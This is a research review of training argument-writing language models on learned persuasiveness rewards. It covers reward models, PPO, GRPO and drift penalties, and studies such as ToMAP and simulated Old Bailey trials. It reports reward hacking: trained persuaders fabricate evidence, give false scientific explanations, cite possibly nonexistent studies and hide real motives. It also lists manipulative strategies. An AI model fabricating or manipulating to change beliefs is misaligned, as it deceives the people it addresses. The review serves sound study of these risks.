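# Training Argument-Writing Models on Learned Persuasiveness Rewards

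## How a persuasiveness score trains an argument writer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Developers can then adjust those probabilities so that the model writes more text that scores highly on some measure. In persuasion training, the text is an argument, and the measure is how convincing people find it or how much it changes readers' opinions. Researchers have used this method to build models that answer hate speech, argue about contested policies and prosecute in simulated trials.

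The *persuader* is the model being trained. The *listener* is the person or model it addresses, and a *judge* is any human or machine that rates arguments. The *persuasiveness reward* is the number the persuader is trained to raise.

To argue for a ban on payday loans, for example, a persuader model writes several drafts. A scoring model gives each draft a number between 0 and 1, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more common. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) contains many short arguments with human ratings, including some on this topic. Few people would object to a model learning to prefer "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt", which has the top score of 1, to "i think the same as you, they should ban", which has 0.09.

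Now suppose the persuader produces two more drafts. The first includes a made-up statistic, that 68 percent of payday borrowers lose their homes within two years. The second makes a qualified argument: the loans leave many borrowers worse off, and although a ban would push some of them to worse lenders, it is still the better policy. The first draft is shorter, more specific and more certain, and a judge with no way to check the statistic may well score it higher.

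An argument is *sound* if its premises are true and support its conclusion, whether or not anyone believes it. Persuasiveness depends on the audience, so the same draft can convince a student but not a banking economist. Sound arguments are often persuasive too, because listeners who know the subject reject false premises. But an unsound argument can persuade listeners who cannot check it or do not bother to. Training on a persuasiveness reward therefore improves soundness only if the audience whose judgments the score reflects happens to favour sound arguments.

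Some persuasiveness rewards measure how highly people rate an argument's quality, while others measure *belief shift*, the listener's stated belief after the argument minus the same belief before it. The two can differ because people can rate an argument as good without changing their opinion, or change their opinion after hearing an argument they would not call good.

### Where the number comes from

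A *convincingness classifier* is a model that developers fit to human ratings to predict how people would rate a new argument. Gretz and colleagues, at IBM Research, gathered 30,497 arguments on 71 topics from 280 contributors, each argument between 35 and 210 characters long. Ten raters then said yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use each argument as it stood in a speech on that side of the topic, regardless of their own opinion. One of the dataset's two scores is the share of raters who said yes, with more weight for raters who tended to agree with their peers. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier dataset whose raters were also asked about use in a persuasive speech. Toledo and colleagues expected the ratings to favour efficient phrasing and to be lower for arguments with typos.

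The question was not about whether the argument was true. To find out what the scores tracked, Gretz and colleagues had experts grade 100 of the arguments on ten qualities, each on a three-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring fifths differed most in relevance to the issue (0.72 points) and effectiveness in persuading (0.64).

The ratings are also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters averaged 0.12 on quality, compared with 0.83 on which side an argument took. When the researchers split the ten raters of each argument into two groups of five, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.42. The best classifier they trained reached a correlation of about 0.52 with the human scores on topics it had not seen, compared with 0.21 for argument length alone. The classifier's correlation rose to about 0.7 on the best and worst tenths of the arguments.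 It is therefore fairly good at distinguishing strong arguments from very weak ones, but much worse at distinguishing among decent arguments, which probably make up most of a capable persuader's drafts.

In *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used such a classifier to train a model that writes replies to hate speech. They averaged three scores into one reward: how clearly the reply opposes the hateful statement, how good an argument it is, and how free it is of toxic language. They then retrained the model, leaving out one score at a time. Without the toxicity score, measured toxicity rose from 0.067 to 0.107, while argument quality barely changed (0.824 to 0.823). Rewarding some qualities does not directly protect a quality left out of the reward, and none of the three scores measured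 truth.

Ratings on a graded scale have a familiar weakness, in that one person's 7 is another person's 5. A *preference model* avoids it by starting from choices between pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula ties each choice to a hidden score s for each argument:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(s_a − s_b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

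*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to fit the scores. Developers give a language model a new output, a single score for the whole text, and train it to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected) over the recorded choices. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen argument 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Once fitted, the model can score arguments that no judge has compared.

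Pairs can also come from behaviour. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, searched 180 million tweets from company accounts for pairs with similar content, usually from the same account and at most 45 days apart, where one tweet drew markedly more likes. They found about 1.57 million such pairs and trained models directly to turn the less-liked tweet into the more-liked one. This approach provides plenty of data without paid raters, but a like is weak evidence that a tweet changed someone's mind.

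Another source of reward is a *predictor of belief change*. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talk with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again. The team used 56,283 of these conversations to train a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to predict from the conversation so far how much the person's belief would change. This predictor rests on more direct evidence about people than the other common sources of reward, but it is expensive. It also rewards whatever changed the participants' beliefs, including any false claims that did so.

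The cheapest source is a *model listener*, a second language model that hears the argument and reports its own opinion. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, asked such a listener after each turn how far it agreed with the claim, from 0 to 4, and how far it agreed with the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. They combined the answers into one score:

S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

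When a turn moves the listener closer to 1, the reward is the fraction of the remaining distance it covered. Moving the listener from 0.25 to 0.5 earns a third of a point, while an equal move from 0.75 to 1 earns a full point, because Han and colleagues reasoned that the last stretch is the hardest.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), a persuader model prosecutes historical cases from London's Old Bailey before a model juror, which gives a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A speech that moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.8 by quoting the evidence earns the same reward as one that does so by *fabrication*, which means presenting factual claims as evidence when the available sources do not support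 them. Other projects, such as *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), use a simulated audience instead of a single listener.

### From a number to a changed model

The simplest way to use any of these rewards is *best-of-n selection*. The persuader writes n candidate texts, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is used. The persuader's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) don't change. Hackenburg and colleagues did this at every turn of a conversation, with at least 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another. The method multiplies the computation needed for every reply, and it can only pick from what the persuader would have written anyway. It added 2.3 percentage points of persuasion for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial models. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' candidates were too similar for selection to help much.

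*Rejection fine-tuning* makes the effect of selection permanent by training the persuader only on the highest-scoring responses. In Lambert's account, the developer collects perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt in a set, scores them all, and keeps either the best response to each prompt or the best ones overall. Ordinary training then raises the probability that the persuader writes each token of a kept response at that point in the text.

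Rejection fine-tuning has worked poorly in persuasion. Han and colleagues trained their persuader on the conversations in which it had moved the listener at all. This raised a small Qwen model's average belief shift from 11.8 to 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, while reinforcement learning raised it to 14.6. A small Llama model went from 12.4 to 12.7 with rejection fine-tuning and to 21.8 with reinforcement learning. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a similar method, training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier study, and found a gain of 0.26 points that they could not distinguish from zero. In *Moloch's Bargain*, rejection fine-tuning generally did worse than a method that also learns from the audience's written comments. Rejection fine-tuning discards most of the information in the scores because it treats all successful arguments alike and learns nothing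 from failures.

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. The two studies above that trained against a quality classifier and a two-sided agreement score both used *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO. The persuader writes a text and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score at that point. The *advantage*, A, is the actual score minus the expected score. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the text where A is positive and lowers it where A is negative.

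A single lucky draft could still drag the model a long way, so PPO caps each update. Write ρ for a token's new probability divided by its probability when the persuader wrote the draft. For each token, training maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. Say ε is 0.2, the advantage is positive, and the token started at a probability of 10 percent. Once its probability passes 12 percent the expression stops growing, and so does the incentive to raise the token further, until the persuader writes fresh drafts and the comparison starts again from the new level.

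Wei and colleagues used a leaner variant, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), for 100 training steps. It has no value function. The persuader writes a group of texts for the same prompt, and the group itself supplies the expectation:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four speeches for the prosecution move the juror by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the advantages are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Every token in the most successful speech gets the same advantage of +1.67. If that speech contained an apt quotation from a witness and an invented detail, training makes both more likely, whichever of them moved the juror. Over many groups, chance associations should mostly cancel out. But a habit that consistently correlates with high scores will become more common even if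 it does not contribute to them, so a rise in fabrication during training does not by itself prove that fabrication persuades.

### The penalty for drift

All of these rewards stand in for something the developer cares about more, and a persuader under enough pressure will find texts that score well for bad reasons. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The standard restraint is a charge for moving away from the starting model, and Lambert reports that most implementations in 2026 include one. Training then maximises

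average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the persuader's current probability for each text and p_ref is the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p / p_ref) over the texts the persuader now writes. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large when the persuader often writes things the starting model almost never wrote. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model.

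This objective has an exact solution, which shows where training is heading:

p*(text) = p_ref(text) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging turns the objective into a constant minus β times the divergence between p and the right-hand side above. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when p equals the right-hand side. The ideal persuader is therefore the starting model with every text reweighted by an exponential of its score.

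As an illustration, suppose raters in the payday loan example prefer the draft with the made-up statistic to the sound, hedged draft 73 percent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the draft with the made-up statistic then scores about 1 point higher. Suppose also that the starting model writes only these two kinds of argument, and uses the made-up statistic 10 percent of the time. The solution above multiplies the odds of the made-up kind, which start at 1 to 9, by exp(1/β).

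| Price of drift, β | Odds multiplied by | Share with a made-up statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% |

The model wrote made-up drafts one time in ten at first and now writes them habitually, even though about a quarter of the raters' choices went against them. Best-of-n selection has much the same effect without any training. If every made-up draft outscores every hedged one, a made-up draft wins whenever the batch contains at least one. The size of the score gap no longer matters, because selection depends only on which draft scores highest. The chance that a made-up draft wins is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 percent, with 12 candidates and 88 percent with 20.

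The drift penalty does little to prevent this. It penalizes text that was improbable under the starting model, and a false statistic need not be improbable. Models wrote this way before anyone rewarded them for persuading. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, trained a model to argue a given side on a given aspect of a topic, with no reward for convincingness. A sample output in the paper opens with "Studies show" and links living near nuclear power plants with cancer, but names no study.

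The same arithmetic can also make fabrication rarer. If the raters check the figure and prefer the hedged draft 73 percent of the time, the gap is −1, and at β = 0.25 the share of made-up statistics falls from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. The training method is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which draft the raters prefer.

Real training runs depart from the formula because scores vary within each kind of argument, the learned reward is sometimes wrong, and developers usually stop well before the optimum. The β values in the table are not typical settings, because the right β depends on the scale of the reward. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), which trained a model to play the listener, set its drift coefficient at 0.01. With that coefficient, a score gap of 1 would multiply the odds by e^100 if training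 reached the optimum, so in practice much of the limit on drift comes from the number of training steps and the size of each update.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers draw different lessons from experiments with persuasiveness rewards. Some think these rewards produce better arguments, because persuading a listener takes relevance, variety and answers to objections. Others think that rewarding only belief change teaches deception, since a false claim that persuades earns as much reward as a true one. A third group blames judges' inability to check what they read, and expects the damage to shrink when judges can check. A fourth group would keep the reward for persuasion and add an opponent, who has a strong incentive to expose false claims before the judge decides.

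The disagreement is about a few questions that experiments can address. Do simulated audiences respond as people do? Do false claims make arguments more persuasive, or do they just tend to appear in persuasive arguments? Does training make arguments longer, more confident and more rhetorical? Can a better reward fix the arguments, and how much persuasiveness would they lose?

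## The view that persuasiveness rewards produce better arguments

People who train models to persuade start from the fact that much persuasion is worth doing well. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) give clinical counselling, public-health work and crisis de-escalation as examples. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng et al. (2026) train a persuader to ask for charitable donations. The persuader earns reward when the listener agrees to give and loses some when the listener changes their mind.

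Developers also need a way to train models on questions that have no established answer. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a model that writes arguments for and against factual claims, and the reward is highest when those arguments lead to the correct verdict. This method only works for claims already known to be true or false. Nobody can label "governments should ban payday loans" that way, yet some arguments about it are plainly better than others, and a persuasiveness score turns that difference into a number that training can use.

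The boldest claim for this view, which experiments can test, is that a model can learn to argue skillfully from persuasiveness rewards. An argument tends to fail if it ignores the listener's real worry or repeats a point that has already failed. A model that learns from thousands of such failures should therefore learn to stay relevant, vary its points and answer objections, without anyone programming it to do so.

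### A 2024 system for answering hate speech

The counterspeech system of Hengle and colleagues is an early example. They thought existing systems wrote fluent but generic replies because hateful posts are short and imply more than they state. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter model to explain seven aspects of an offensive statement, including whom it targets, what it implies and how the targets might feel. They then used 13,952 replies to 3,488 hateful statements to train the model to write replies that inform, question, denounce or show empathy.

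They applied reinforcement learning only after this, using the combined reward for opposing the statement, arguing well and avoiding toxic language. The argument-quality part of the reward came from a classifier they fitted to about 27,000 rated arguments. Reinforcement learning cut measured toxicity from 0.101 to 0.067 but raised the quality score only slightly, from 0.815 to 0.824.

Human judges saw a much bigger difference. A panel of 35 specialists in language technology and social science compared replies from the system with and without the reinforcement learning stage. They preferred the trained version's replies for argumentative effectiveness 81 percent of the time and for relevance 72 percent of the time. This is good evidence that training on the combined reward led to replies that experts found better argued. It doesn't show which part of the reward caused the improvement, because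 the panel did not see versions trained on each part alone.

The panel also judged the system more effective than ChatGPT 62 percent of the time. But ChatGPT scored higher on the automatic quality measure, at 0.914 to the trained system's 0.824. A developer relying on that measure alone would have picked the system the specialists liked less. No one tested whether the replies changed the minds of people who post hate speech or read it.

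### A persuader that estimates what its listener thinks

Han and colleagues changed the reward from judged quality to belief shift. They think language models argue badly over several turns because the models state a position, repeat it, and pay little attention to what the other side thinks. Their system is called ToMAP, short for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader, after the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want.

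A persuader model and a listener model discuss a contested claim, usually for three turns each. The training claims come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. The listener's instructions make it start out opposed. The reward is based on the listener's two-sided agreement score. If a turn lowers agreement, the persuader receives a penalty equal to the fraction of existing agreement lost. For instance, a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 gives a reward of −0.5.

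ToMAP adds two modules. The *counterclaim predictor* is the persuader itself, prompted to give the best reasons for the opposite view. The *attitude predictor* is a small separate network that estimates from the conversation how much the listener agrees with each reason. Han and colleagues trained it on 25,300 examples of the listener's real answers. The predictor chose the correct attitude out of five 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a prompted GPT-4o and 20 percent for guessing.

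The persuader then receives three counterclaims, each with an estimate of how much the listener agrees with it. In one example, the persuader argues against the office of US vice president. The listener's estimated agreement is 8 out of 8 that the vice president usefully supports the president, 7 out of 8 that the country needs someone first in line to take over, and only 4 out of 8 with the counterclaim about the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. A persuader that has learned to use these numbers can focus on the Senate counterclaim and ignore the other two.

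The table shows the average belief shift on a 100-point scale. Each listener column averages over three collections of topics. Both trained persuaders have 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and were trained only against the Qwen listener.

| Persuader | Qwen listener | Llama listener | Phi-4 listener | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persuasion training | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.54 |
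| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.76 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.60 |
| Qwen, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.48 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 12.37 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 | 21.76 |
| Llama, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 24.35 |

The small Qwen persuader with ToMAP scores 39 percent higher than GPT-4o on the overall average. It also scores higher than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 (17.27) and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 (17.02), though Han and colleagues call those differences marginal.

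Plain reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader about five points worse than its untrained version against Phi-4, and the loss appeared in all three topic collections. With ToMAP, it did roughly as well against Phi-4 as the untrained version. Against the Llama listener, the Qwen persuader did slightly worse with ToMAP than with plain reinforcement learning. The Llama persuader, by contrast, improved against every listener. So training against one listener can make a model more or less persuasive to others, and the starting model seems to matter a lot.

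Plain reinforcement learning also made the Qwen persuader repetitive. Late in training, up to 12 percent of the eight-token sequences in one turn also appeared in the turn before. Han and colleagues had included a penalty for repetition, but it applied only to overlap above 10 percent and had a weight of 0.1. A turn with 12 percent overlap therefore lost only 0.002 points, while the persuasion reward ranges from −1 to 1. In ten-turn conversations, the plainly trained persuader's gains levelled off and then shrank, leaving it only about one point ahead of the untrained model. ToMAP kept gaining and finished nearly 12 points ahead of the untrained model.

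This fits the developers' account quite well, since the version that repeated itself did stall in long conversations. But the raw persuasion reward did not produce variety until the developers gave the persuader a list of objections to work through.

### How much of the gain is argumentative skill

Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the persuasion strategies in the conversations. Compared with the untrained model, the ToMAP persuader more often sought common ground, answered objections before the listener raised them, and made concessions. It relied less on rhetorical devices, social pressure and appeals to authority, and offered evidence slightly more often. This is the best evidence in the paper that persuasiveness rewards produce better arguments, since one would expect the opposite pattern if a reward for belief shift simply taught manipulation.

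The labels can be misleading, though. In the definition GPT-4o received, a "concession" means getting the listener to accept something mild and then leading them towards something more controversial, rather than admitting that the other side has a point. An "evidential appeal" could be a fact, a statistic or a piece of logical reasoning. In the example argument that Han and colleagues print, the passage with this label is a claim that too much emphasis on productivity causes stress and burnout, with no data or source.

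The comparison is also between ToMAP and the untrained model. ToMAP's prompt lists the listener's likely objections for the persuader to refute, which would encourage pre-emptive rebuttal even if the reward had no effect. A comparison with the plainly trained persuader would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the reward.

Other experiments do show that training mattered, because the ToMAP persuader learned to use information about the listener. Adding the counterclaims and attitude estimates to the untrained Qwen model's prompt barely changed its score against the Qwen listener, from 8.4 to 8.2. The trained ToMAP persuader scored 19.2 with this information and 14.5 without it.

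A version of ToMAP trained with the counterclaims but without the attitude estimates reached only 11.9, below the 14.7 of plain reinforcement learning. Replacing the estimates with the listener's actual attitudes gave 19.4, hardly better than the estimates. So the advantage came mostly from knowing which objections this particular listener held, and how firmly. A model could use that knowledge to teach or to deceive, and the belief shift would look the same in both cases.

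*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to infer from a large belief shift that the persuader understood its listener. Persuaders tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. In one experiment the target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts bore on its assigned values. OpenAI's o3 model did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Yet o3 outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people, and Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric could account for this. ToMAP resembles the easier condition, because a separate network gives the persuader an estimate of the listener's attitudes.

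To check their measure, Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 conversations and infer the model listener's final attitude from what it had written. The experts' inferences matched the attitude the listener reported 78 percent of the time, which shows that its stated opinion usually fits its side of the conversation. The researchers did not ask the experts whether they themselves were persuaded, so the check does not show whether the gains would carry over to people.

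### Persuasion as a game of information

Cheng and You (2025) offer a more principled defence in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They recall an old dispute over speech by people with a stake in the outcome, which some writers saw as manipulation by elites and others as a useful source of information. Their framework comes from *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. It explains how a speaker can influence a fully rational listener without deceiving them.

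Suppose that 30 percent of a factory's devices work, and that a buyer will only take a device that is at least 50 percent likely to work. The buyer buys nothing if there is no test, and buys the 30 percent that work if there is a perfect one. But the factory can publicly commit to a laxer test that passes every working device and three in seven of the broken ones. Then 60 percent of the devices pass, and half of those work, so a buyer who knows exactly how lax the test is will still buy every device that passes. This doubles the factory's sales compared with a perfect test, without changing the buyer's average belief. The 60 percent that pass each have a one-in-two chance of working and the rest have none, which averages to the original 30 percent.

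In Cheng and You's setup, a persuader writes a message to influence a listener's stance, which is measured on a scale from 1 to 7. The reward is the score of the listener's final stance minus the score the persuader could expect without sending a message. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700 examples with a single 8-billion-parameter Llama listener, then tested it on two listeners not used in training.

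In three-round conversations, training with PPO raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the Llama listener used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 on a Mistral listener, and from 0.80 to 0.86 on a Qwen listener. GRPO gave similar results. Cheng and You conclude that the persuader learned more than how to exploit the listener it trained against. The Mistral result supports this conclusion, but the Qwen gain is small, and all three listeners are models of about the same size that may share weaknesses. The absolute gains are also modest. DeepSeek-R1, without such training, moved the Llama listener by 1.27 points, compared with 0.38 for the PPO-trained persuader.

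The theory's reassurance about deception does not apply to this training. In the factory example, the seller is bound by a test whose result must follow from the device's real condition according to a published rule. Cheng and You's persuader has no such rule. It receives a claim and an instruction to argue for it, and its reward depends on the listener's final position, whether or not the claim is true. The theory builds honesty into the test, but here the listener is only told to assume it, in a prompt stating that the sender "still uses the information objectively".

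### Rewarding progress at every turn

Liu and colleagues make the newest version of the builders' case. They object that a single reward at the end of a conversation gives the persuader little information about which moves worked. After each of the listener's replies, their method uses a temporary copy of the conversation to ask the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open than before. Each answer's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The reward for the turn is half the change in the average score, so a rise from −0.4 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.3. The persuader also receives a larger reward or penalty based on the listener's final decision, adjusted by a judge model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

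With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios on subjects such as healthcare and personal finance. The best version without the turn-by-turn reward reached 35.8 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, using only a prompt, reached 25.8 percent. The gain came from listeners who would otherwise have stayed undecided, since refusals did not fall. The trained model also did well with two listeners it had not trained against, winning 75 percent acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent from Claude Haiku 4.5.

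The trained persuader asked an open question about the listener's concerns in about 80 percent of its opening turns. It then asked fewer questions and moved on to concrete plans and requests for a commitment. Nobody had told it to work in this order. A good counsellor would recognise the pattern, and it is probably the clearest example of a persuasion reward producing what looks like real skill.

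Liu and colleagues built the simulated listener to reward that skill. Pressure makes it more resistant, and a strategy that has failed repeatedly stops working for good, so asking questions and changing approach work better. This strengthens the optimistic case in one way, because it suggests that developers can get better habits by designing better listeners. But it also means that the habits came partly from the psychology written into the simulation, and real people may not respond the same way.

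Even here, doubling the weight on the turn-by-turn reward cut acceptance to 30 percent at best. The persuader still made the listener feel more open, but got agreement much less often.

### Whether anyone checked the facts

Neither the ToMAP paper nor Cheng and You's paper reports checking whether the trained persuader's claims were true. ToMAP's prompt forbids unverified information, but its reward consists of the persuasion score plus small terms for format, repetition and length. Breaking the rule therefore lowers the reward only if the listener objects. The ToMAP paper warns that others could misuse persuasive models to spread misinformation, but it does not test whether the training itself encourages this.

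Cheng and You describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion. Their 45 human participants read 149 transcripts and judged whether the *listener* had updated its opinion reasonably. Depending on the round, 77 to 85 percent of their judgments were that it had moved in a reasonable direction. The persuader in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1, not one of the newly trained models.

The sample conversations show why a check was needed. One claim is that ice melts into water when sufficiently heated. The untrained persuader gives a short, correct explanation, and the listener stays "somewhat neutral". After PPO training, the persuader writes several paragraphs and falsely says that continued heating gradually raises the melting point. At a fixed pressure, pure ice melts at a fixed temperature. The listener now leans towards the claim and says the explanation of what affects the melting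 point increased its confidence.

In another conversation, about whether to ban smartphones for under-16s, the listener asks the GRPO-trained persuader for empirical studies, and it cites two, with authors and dates. Cheng and You do not say whether the studies exist or found what the persuader says they found. The transcripts show that a persuader can move a listener closer to its view with a false explanation, and that nothing in the reward would correct it. A couple of transcripts can't establish how common errors are or that training caused them.

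Developers can also score arguments for accuracy. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that plans, drafts and revises an argument, with a language model scoring each draft for factual accuracy, persuasiveness and coherence. In the reported results, a version built on DeepSeek-v3.2 scored lower on factual accuracy than on the other two qualities for all three sets of topics. In Wei and colleagues' simulated trials, which also rewarded belief shift, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

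## The view that rewarding belief change alone teaches deception

That rise in fabrication is the main evidence for a second view of persuasion training. People who hold this view can accept that persuaders learn some useful habits. But they object that when the reward depends only on belief change, true and invented reasons can earn it equally, so training strengthens whichever kind the persuader finds more easily.

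It is often easier to persuade someone with invented facts than with real ones. The real facts of a case are fixed, and some are weak or help the other side. When the listener says that something is missing, an honest persuader has only those facts to work with, while a dishonest one can make up whatever is missing. If the listener cannot check, the dishonest persuader loses nothing by doing so. This can happen without anyone asking for dishonesty, and *Moloch's Bargain* describes similar unrequested misbehaviour in models trained to compete for audiences.

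Most persuasion games are poor tests of this argument because they have no record to check claims against. In one scenario from Liu and colleagues, a hospital's chief medical officer must persuade a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol he helped to pioneer. The listener is instructed to end the conversation if two turns in a row bring no new information, evidence or concession. The persuader therefore needs new material for up to ten turns, but a test scenario describes the situation and goal in only about 110 words, plus a short character profile. The persuader probably has to make up some of the figures and precedents that Liu and colleagues count as evidence, and because the hospital is also fictional, nobody could say which of them are lies.

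In the same scenario, a persuader will also tend to do better if it hides its strongest real reason. The officer is in a hurry because accreditors have already flagged the old protocol, but the doctor's instructions make him resist harder at any hint of an administrative motive. Liu and colleagues leave ethical constraints on the persuader to future work.

### A trial with a fixed case file

Wei and colleagues used records from the Old Bailey because they wanted a setting where they could tell grounded claims from invented ones. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, a paper from Princeton, had already divided transcripts of trials held there between 1674 and 1913 into separate items of evidence, each a short summary of something a witness said or a constable found. For that paper, a Google model rated how strongly each item counted for or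 against guilt, and people recruited online largely agreed with the ratings.

Wei and colleagues dropped four cases with no evidence, which left 1,221 trials. They trained on 1,121 and kept 100 for testing. In each of the three rounds, the persuader reads the charge and the list of evidence, reasons privately, and then writes a speech of about 500 words. The juror, a larger model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B), reads the charge and the speech but not the list. It then gives a probability of guilt and its reasons, and the persuader reads both before writing its next speech.

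The juror has a neutral version, which starts at a probability of 0.5, and a stubborn version, which starts at 0.1. The stubborn version has instructions to discount vague or rhetorical arguments and to demand decisive, corroborated proof.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen persuaders with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and a drift coefficient of 0.01. The reward was the belief shift over the three rounds plus 0.1 times the format score. GRPO compares attempts at the same case, which all start from the same belief, so the starting belief cancels out. Apart from the format bonus, training therefore rewards only how sure of guilt the juror is at the end.

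The prompt instructs the persuader to "Be honest about what you present" and describes wrongful convictions as a loss for the prosecution, but the reward has no term for truth or for whether the defendant is guilty. The Princeton team's formal description of the game is closer to what the reward measures, because there the prosecution does best when the court convicts, regardless of the truth.

### What counted as misconduct

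To see how the speeches changed, Wei and colleagues extended an existing list of persuasion techniques to 42 strategies. They classified 11 as misaligned and the other 31 as acceptable, including logical appeals, storytelling and citing experts.

| Group | Strategy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distortive | False information | Claiming evidence that is not in the case file (fabrication) |
| Distortive | Misrepresentation | Distorting an item that is in the file |
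| Distortive | Rumours | Presenting gossip or hearsay as part of the record |
| Distortive | False promises | Offering rewards that will never come |
| Coercive | Belief coercion | Dictating a probability or a verdict to the juror |
| Coercive | Procedural manipulation | Misstating the standard or burden of proof |
| Coercive | Authority impersonation | Speaking as an official who can give the juror orders |
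| Coercive | Social punishment | Using group pressure to force agreement |
| Coercive | Creating dependency | Making someone reliant on the speaker |
| Coercive | Discouragement | Lowering someone's confidence to influence them |
| Coercive | Threats | Warning of harm to get compliance |

The line between the two classes is open to dispute. The acceptable list includes appeals to fear and guilt, time pressure, playing to a listener's existing biases, and small cues that influence people without their noticing. Many people would call some of those manipulative. Belief coercion, in the other class, covers a prosecutor who says that the evidence pushes the probability of guilt above 90 percent. That is fairly mild, especially when the persuader's prompt explains that the juror updates by Bayes' rule. Fabrication is easier to define, so the count of fabrications is the more reliable measure.

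An auditor model reads the speeches next to the case file and counts each new, checkable fact that appears in no item, such as a named person, a document, a date or a number. Its instructions exclude unjustified inferences, distorted versions of real items, statements that something is absent, and doubtful cases. These rules should make the count cautious, but it is not perfectly accurate. For example, Wei and colleagues list as fabricated the claim that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of a killing, though the rules appear to exclude such statements. A detail that was true of the historical trial would also count as fabricated if the summary had left it out.

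The auditor is the same Qwen model that plays the juror. Doctoral students in language technology checked its verdicts on 30 games. They agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the students saw the auditor's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The 30 games came from untrained persuaders and persuaders trained with a penalty for misconduct. None came from the persuaders trained on belief shift alone, whose fabrications matter most here.

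### What training changed

Training worked very well by its own measure, raising the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter persuader and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The juror started at a belief of 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. It finished at about 0.96 on average across the 100 test trials, which leaves very little room for it to be less sure in the weak cases than in the strong ones.

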